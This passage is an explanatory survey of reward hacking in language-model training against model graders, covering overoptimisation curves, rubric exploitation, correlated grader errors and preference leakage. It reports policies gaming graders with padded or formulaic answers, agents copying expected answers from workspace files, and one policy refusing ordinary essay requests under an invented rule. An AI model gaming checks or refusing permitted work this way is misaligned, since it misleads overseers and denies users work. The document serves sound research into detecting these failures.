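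| Model | SimpleQA, same grader as the reward | AA-Omniscience, different grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model before training | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| After GRPO | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| After the researchers' own method | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Related model that answers directly, not trained here | 22.1% | 10.5% |

The researchers' method starts some training replies with the opening words of a direct answer, which teaches the model to answer before reasoning further. It raised scores by 9.4 points on the test that used the same grader as the reward and by 2.5 points on the other test. Ordinary GRPO raised them by 4.7 and 0.6 points, respectively.

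The last row of the table suggests caution in treating the difference as evidence that the policy learned to tailor its answers to GPT-4o's grading. The model that answers directly did better than the untrained reasoning model on SimpleQA and worse on AA-Omniscience, although neither had been trained against this grader. The two tests therefore favour different styles of answering, and training moved the policy towards the style that does well on SimpleQA. Separating the two causes would have required grading the same SimpleQA answers with a second grader.

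They noticed that the choice of grader mattered, because weaker graders could mark very long wrong answers as correct, which misled the policy during training. The grading prompt distinguishes wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, but the reward gave both 0, so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A test report can list the two separately, but this reward did not train the policy to treat them differently.

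## What happens to the score when a model is trained to raise it

The score a grader gives during training can keep rising after the model's answers have stopped improving, and even while they get worse. Researchers first measured this with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Experiments in 2026 found the same pattern with language models that grade answers against a rubric.

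### The gold score and the proxy score

Tracking the true quality of answers throughout a training run requires many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this need by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. The researchers used the gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score and checked its answers with the gold model during training.

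Both scores rose at first. The gold score then peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the researchers describe the policy's gain in gold score as

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. Roughly, α reflects how much the policy gains by following the proxy, and β reflects how much it loses because of the proxy's errors.

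In this formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to 0.98 by d = 5. At d = 7.4, the policy is no better than before training. A better proxy has a smaller β. With α still at 1 and β at 0.25, the gain would peak at 5.0 when d is 20.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results in the experiments. A larger policy started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller one's. A penalty on the KL divergence, like the one in GRPO's formula, had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold scores also come from a model, not people, so the study doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

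Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no reliable benefit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter.

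Not every imperfect grader makes answers worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that bias does no harm if it is the same for every answer. Ordinary random noise makes the score overstate the improvement, but the answers still improve. In a simple model by Gao and colleagues, if the noise varies as much as true quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality.

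Quality falls only if the grader's errors grow as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grader that keeps rewarding longer answers well after the extra text has stopped helping.

### The same curve with rubrics

These formulas don't apply directly to a prompted grader, because it doesn't learn from a set of comparisons, but its score can follow the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

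The score from Claude's grading peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini's grading climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. Claude being too strict by a constant amount couldn't cause these falls. They could occur if Claude graded less accurately as the answers changed, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but they also found that the policy's answers became increasingly formulaic.

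A team can't rely on the training grader to choose between two trained models. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) compared two training methods that used the same rubric grader. The method with the lower training score (0.549 against 0.564) scored higher with an independent grader (0.317 against 0.271).

### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two possible causes of a misleading score. The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

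To study the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training steps. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training graders, but its scores were not used to train the policy. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

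The researchers measured how much of the policy's new credit was false. They call this the exploitation rate:

E = Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ.

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Nᵢ is 1 if the training grader marks the criterion as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and Jᵢ is 1 if all three panel members say it isn't met. Suppose the training grader for the kettle replies starts giving credit for stating the 30-day limit (4 points), explaining how to start the return (3) and asking for the order number (2). If the whole panel rejects only the explanation, the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. If at least one panel member accepts the explanation, the rate is 0.

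| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was false by the panel's standard. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

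The exploitation rate covers only newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the final score was false. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy has stopped improving. A grader may change its verdict on borderline criteria from one checkpoint to the next, and those changes make up more of the new credit when there is little real improvement.

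HealthBench provides a separate check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded each policy's replies to 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the strong grader gained about 10 points and kept nearly all of them. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%). It still finished well above the untrained model. The weak grader's score did not show this decline.

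Before training, the two graders looked much more alike. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on a separate set of answers. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. A team might reasonably have accepted that difference of four to six points to save money on a test, but in training, the cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini, led to far more false credit.

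The same comparison limits how far anyone can trust the panel. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, and requiring all three to agree on a rejection didn't improve on that. Some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs may therefore have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

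### Three kinds of grader error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. They had one model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions into three kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | The criterion required at least three items, each explained. The grader accepted several relevant examples without checking this. | 36.0% |
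| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | The criterion required a recommendation and the reason for it. The grader accepted the recommendation alone. | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely | The criterion required a specific claim. The grader accepted an answer on the same topic. | 29.4% |

One of the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader that matches too loosely might accept "Your blood volume changes during pregnancy".

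GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions across three broad categories, and those proportions barely changed during training. The policy seems to have mostly learned to write more answers of the kinds that the graders already misjudged, although a new trick could go unnoticed with categories this broad. This fits a finding by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already writes that kind of answer, and how often the grader wrongly passes it.

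### A signal for when to stop

A team could use the panel's score to decide when to stop training, but three expensive models would have to grade every test answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities, and they call it the self-internalization gap.

To measure it, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it answer each test prompt ten times. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

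Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

Suppose the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 when it can see the rubric and 0.45 when it can't. The gap is log(0.45/0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the 0.45 to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. A gap near zero means the policy answers much the same way whether or not it can see the rubric.

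Answers written by a model that can see the rubric make a good target because they score much higher. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. No checkpoint trained with the weak grader scored above 0.38 when it couldn't see the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score was always highest at or near the end of the run. A team that stopped training when the gap was smallest would have ended up close to the best checkpoint without paying for a panel, but it would have needed access to the policy's token probabilities, which not every hosted training service provides.

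### A rubric that leaves out what matters

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the final policy from the medical run with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

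The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. They covered more of each subject but also made more false claims.

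The rubrics favored adding material, which is a plausible explanation for the longer, less accurate answers, but the researchers didn't test it by training on differently weighted rubrics. About 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share of avoidance criteria met from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second removed less than 0.2, so a policy could add material with little risk to its score.

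The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and told the graders to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model.

The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns things to avoid. The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, while its HealthBench score rose by about 10 points. Training with the strong grader therefore made the policy do more of what physicians had asked for, but somewhat worsened other qualities. Overall quality in medicine, as rated by GPT-5.4, also fell less with the strong grader (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points).

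A team would not have detected this problem from the self-internalization gap. The gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, and it kept shrinking until the end of the runs with the strong grader.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal, using three runs of each training method and two policy sizes. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right. When given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

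The paper attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for missing the most important one, as in the kettle rubric. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any team could make similar edits to check a rubric before using it as a reward.

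The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only by meeting every criterion in that group. This recovered a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

Training on rubrics didn't make every kind of answer worse. On writing tasks, two graders that weren't given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers almost every time, and on dialogue tasks they preferred them more than half the time. Extra material may do less harm in a story than in medical advice.

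### Optimising prompts and agents

One way to optimise an application without training is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues tried this too, and the gold score again rose, then fell. Their formula for this method is R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

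Another way to raise the score is to have a language model rewrite the application's prompt and keep whichever version scores best. Picking the best of several answers can only return something the model already writes occasionally. But a new prompt can change every later answer, as Wahi notes, so one bad instruction can affect them all.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In one case, a model graded whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser's prompt instructed the agent to begin each explanation with a set introduction full of terms the grader favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

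In another case, the error was in the reference answers. A software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the grader marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In an ordinary test, the bad label would have affected the score on only one item, but because the optimiser used that score to change the prompt, the agent could now miss the same fault in every contract.

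Wahi also used an optimiser to improve a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the grader's rubric with a placeholder, and the grader then returned text that the surrounding program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the grader's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the empty prompt.

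Some agents found earlier results stored in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract test cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to the files. The perfect score revealed the copying because one case was faulty. To pass it, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent working honestly from the contract would do.

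Wahi reports incidents from working systems rather than results from a controlled experiment. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. Serious failures were also fairly uncommon. Automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds of optimisation.

Other researchers have optimised prompts against a model grader and found gains that held up under different graders. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), Llama 3.3 guided the search and scored the results, giving the new method's prompts 4.68 on average and a rival method's 4.50. The new method stayed ahead when graders from other model families scored the same outputs. The choice of grader can affect how well a prompt transfers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned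 for a lenient grader transferred better to a strict grader than prompts tuned for a strict grader did to a lenient one.

Wahi's best evidence of a real gain comes from a set of 100 contract cases. A round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The similar gains make it unlikely that the new prompt was just overfitted to the 81 cases, although the same grader scored both groups.

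## When the second grader shares the first one's errors

Testing a trained model with a different grader can still repeat the problems of reusing one. If both graders tend to pass the same bad replies, a policy that learns to fool the training grader will also fool the held-out one. This can happen even though the policy has never received a score from the held-out grader and so can't have learned its weaknesses directly.

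Suppose the shop has two graders, and each wrongly passes 20% of the support assistant's bad replies. If their errors are unrelated, the held-out grader fails 80% of the bad replies that the training grader passes. Now suppose half of each grader's errors are shared. Every grader passes the same 10% of bad replies, and each independently passes a ninth of the rest. Each still passes 20% of bad replies overall, but the held-out grader now fails only 44% of those that the training grader passes. Training makes bad replies that the training grader passes more common, so 44% is a better guide to the held-out grader's specificity after training than the 80% measured beforehand. Even 44% is too high if the policy comes to produce mostly the kind of bad reply that every grader passes.

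### A policy that fooled both graders

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a design like Gao and colleagues', in which a large model stands in for people. The large model, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight OpenAI model that was also the stronger training grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these small graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and were trained on the large model's reasoning as well as its scores.

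The researchers then used the small graders to train three policies with GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts. With the non-reasoning graders, the results resembled Gao and colleagues'. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training grader, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall, and a penalty on KL divergence didn't prevent it. Using gpt-oss-120b as a held-out grader was useful in these runs because the drop in its scores showed that the training scores were false.

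With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores finished high. The score from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A team that looked only at the scores would have concluded that training had worked.

The researchers also read the answers and found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it declined, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added text praising its own refusal. The large model gave this reply 9 out of 9. The policy did much the same throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The grading prompt already included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor, and rewriting the prompt several times to target this pattern didn't help.

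The behaviour also earned high scores from a grader outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. On its harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%, against o3's 86.8%. But a second Llama policy, trained with a grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. This second policy had learned a related trick, which included adding requirements the user had not set and then meeting them.

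The policies based on Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so the result doesn't show that another company's grader would also have overrated the policy. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, Arena-Hard differed from the training set-up in its grader, prompts and scoring method, and those differences weren't enough to expose the policy.

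### Agreement didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, and the score gpt-oss-120b gave the trained policies at the end.

| Training grader | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final score from gpt-oss-120b |
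|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, learned the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, learned the large model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasons but learned only from scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons but learned only from scores | 86.0 | Low |

Agreement would have given a team almost no help in choosing a training grader. The 14B grader with rubrics had the best agreement but produced policies that failed the test, while the 4B grader that had learned the large model's reasoning agreed less well and produced policies that passed.

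A likely explanation is that the small graders that learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learned its blind spots, so a policy that exploited a flaw in one of them would often have exploited a flaw in gpt-oss-120b too. The other small graders would have had flaws that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so it could detect the policies that exploited them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, making a training grader more like the test grader can make the test less informative.

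Other tricks transfer only partly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on grade-school mathematics using graders without access to the correct answers. With Qwen2.5-3B as the grader, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the wrong answers that the graders accepted were fluent solutions with one slip. In one that the larger Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

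Wang gave the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen graders to a Llama model and measured

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that a grader passes before training and F is the share it passes afterwards. If a grader passed half the wrong answers at first, an h of 0.36 would mean that it now passed 68%. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen grader hardly fooled the Llama model, with an h of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. For answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen graders, h was between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those answers were correct ones that the scoring software had misread. In these experiments a grader from another company would have caught some of the false gain and missed some of it. The models were small and all the questions came from one set, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

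### New questions with the same grader

A team may keep its test questions out of training but use the same model to grade answers in both training and testing. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental example. Su compared 16 training runs covering four base models and four mixtures of rewards. In the runs that included general knowledge questions, GPT-4o supplied the reward for those questions using the SimpleQA grading prompt, the combination that Mao and colleagues used. GPT-4o also graded the test on SimpleQA, whose questions the policies never saw in training.

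In 15 runs nothing unusual happened. In the other, a Qwen3-4B policy trained only on general knowledge questions stayed at about 5% on SimpleQA for 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Su checked its answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. (Su doesn't explain why the first figure is so much lower than the 95% in the training logs.)

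The check for the reference answer was a few lines of code. It can miss a correct paraphrase, but it wasn't always stricter than GPT-4o. For the untrained model, it found the reference in 8.0% of answers, while GPT-4o marked 5.3% correct. The two methods gave similar results until training changed the style of the answers.

Grading the answers again didn't reveal the problem. In five more runs, GPT-4o marked between 32% and 34% of them correct and gave at least 95% the same verdict every time. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. To test whether the format was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and their score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that the format raised the score, but GPT-4o could have corrected some answers while rewriting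 them, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference.

Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt for both training and testing, and hasn't seen the behaviour again. Since only one of the original 16 runs showed the behaviour, this is weak evidence that the shorter prompt fixed it.

### Search systems that contain their own grader

A grader can also become part of the application it tests. In 2023, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* warned that if one model both ranked search results and judged their relevance, the system's score would be too high. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 60 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology.

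Umbrela, a model grader, had labelled how relevant each passage was to each question, and people had labelled passages too. For about 8% of pairs of the original systems, the two sets of labels differed on which system was better. The researchers then used Umbrela's labels to reorder every system's results, putting the passages labelled most relevant at the top. This improved the systems according to the human labels, so the technique was worth using.

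When Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its disagreement with people rose to 18% of pairs. Among the top 20 systems, the reported rank correlation of 0.44 implies disagreement on about 28% of pairs. Some of the extra disagreement may have arisen because reordering made the systems more alike, and so harder to rank by any method. But that wouldn't explain why twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. Those high scores were almost guaranteed, because the systems had sorted their results by the same labels that the test used.

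For the shop, the equivalent would be an assistant that writes several replies and sends the customer the one its grounding grader scores highest. Customers might well get better replies. But the same grader could no longer measure how much better they were, because the assistant would already have discarded most of the replies that the grader would fail.

Dietz develops the argument in a 2026 essay, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. A grader agrees well with people on the systems that exist when researchers validate it. Developers then build that grader, or a similar one, into new systems. Systems begin to rank higher on the leaderboard for resembling the grader, and nobody notices because the scores look good. Using several graders, or graders from different companies, doesn't solve this permanently, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz concludes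 that every round of testing needs new human judgments of the current systems.

This argument is strongest for public leaderboards, whose organisers can't control what competitors build. A single company can keep a grader out of its product and its training. That prevents direct use, but the grader can still be related to the model in less obvious ways.

### Graders related to the training data

Many teams train a small model on answers written by a large one. If the same large model later grades the small one, it may favour answers that resemble its own. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models compare the students' answers in pairs.

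Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the grader. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o grades, but only 40% of the time when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. With no ties, the calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for a second student model. The researchers then used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to test different relationships between the grader and the model that wrote the training data.

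| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the grader's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for the student to copy. This suggests that the students mostly pick up a style. In a separate test, the score for one pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style. The graders couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a grader to check for a resemblance won't reveal the problem.

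The leakage score compares graders with each other, so it can't show which of them is right. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on that by checking GPT-4's judgments against human labels. In each comparison, one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to wrongly prefer that model's answer than to wrongly reject it. A correction based on held-out data reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

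A held-out grader can therefore be connected to the policy even if none of its scores were used in training. To check whether its graders are independent, a team needs to know which model wrote its training examples, but vendors often don't disclose what they trained their models on.

### Why nine graders can count as two

A team might take a majority vote among several graders to avoid depending on any one. This works very well if the graders make unrelated errors. The table shows the share of bad replies that a majority of the shop's graders would pass, given that each grader wrongly passes 20% of them.

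| Number of graders | Unrelated errors | Half of each grader's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When graders share half their errors, adding more graders cannot bring the miss rate below 10%, because they all wrongly accept the same one in ten bad replies.

A standard formula expresses this as a number of effective votes. If *k* graders have an average correlation φ between their errors, then

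effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the graders always err together. In the shop's example with shared errors, it is 0.44, so nine graders are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, graders with unrelated errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same figure in real graders. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of graders would give only about 2.6 effective votes.

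The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the 71.8% of the best single model. Kohli calculated that if the nine models had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on about 94% of items. Even when all nine models gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. Having the models reason before answering slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

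Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But ambiguity can't be the main cause of the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 on a different test, where models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed.

Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from an average of 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34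 across families. Its panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual grader. Adding a model from a second company is therefore better than adding a second prompt for the same model, although neither adds a full independent vote.

Shared errors also affect research that uses panels as the standard of truth. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counted a case only when the panel was unanimous, so it would be too low if any panel member made the same mistakes as the training grader.

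Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model with language-model graders. The decision model got 83 items wrong with high confidence that the other graders had also scored. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. When four graders agree against a label, the label may sometimes be wrong, but a vote among them can't show whether it is.

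### What makes a second grader more independent

Graders that read the same text and apply the same criteria can make the same mistakes, even if different vendors built them. Suppose the shop's refund agent learns to write "I've confirmed your email address" without checking it. A second language model that reads only the conversation may accept this claim, just as the training grader did. A grader that reads the log of tool calls can detect that no check took place, even if it runs on the same model as the training grader. So giving the second grader different evidence can matter more than changing its vendor.

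In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tested a version of this on programming tasks by replacing one vote in a panel of models with the result of running a test suite. The estimated number of effective votes didn't change, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on the items the panel had decided by a single vote, the only ones where changing one vote can alter the result. The number of effective votes is an average over all items, so it can hide an improvement concentrated in close decisions. The experiment also shows the limit of one independent vote. When eight of the nine voters make the same mistake, the test suite is outvoted. A failed test should therefore reject the answer outright instead of counting as one vote among nine.

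When an output can't be checked with code, a model can check it against a source. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreed verdict on a factual claim is likely to be wrong, and sends those cases to a grader that has the relevant documents. For the support assistant, the grounding grader could make this check.

Grading by different criteria can expose what a shared rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric, and adding more models with the same rubric wouldn't have revealed this.

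A training check and a test check can still share errors when both are written in code, because if they come from the same rulebook, both miss whatever it omits. They need separate sources for what counts as correct, such as the rulebook for one and a list of past complaints for the other.

People are the most independent source of judgments available for many tasks, though they also share some mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate comes from pooled labels, because the data didn't track individual people. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's verdict first tended to adopt it, even when it was wrong.

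In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a person without special expertise could have seen that the policy was refusing to write an essay. Wang's example needs a little more care, since a reader who doesn't add up the pictures may also accept 31. The shop would learn the most from labeling replies that the trained assistant wrote and both graders passed, because any error in them is one the second grader missed.

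## Ways to share and to separate graders

A team that trains against a grader can separate training from testing to different degrees. It can hold back some prompts for testing, test with a stronger grader, test on different criteria, or have people read a sample of the answers. The table compares these options with plain reuse.

| Arrangement | Extra cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
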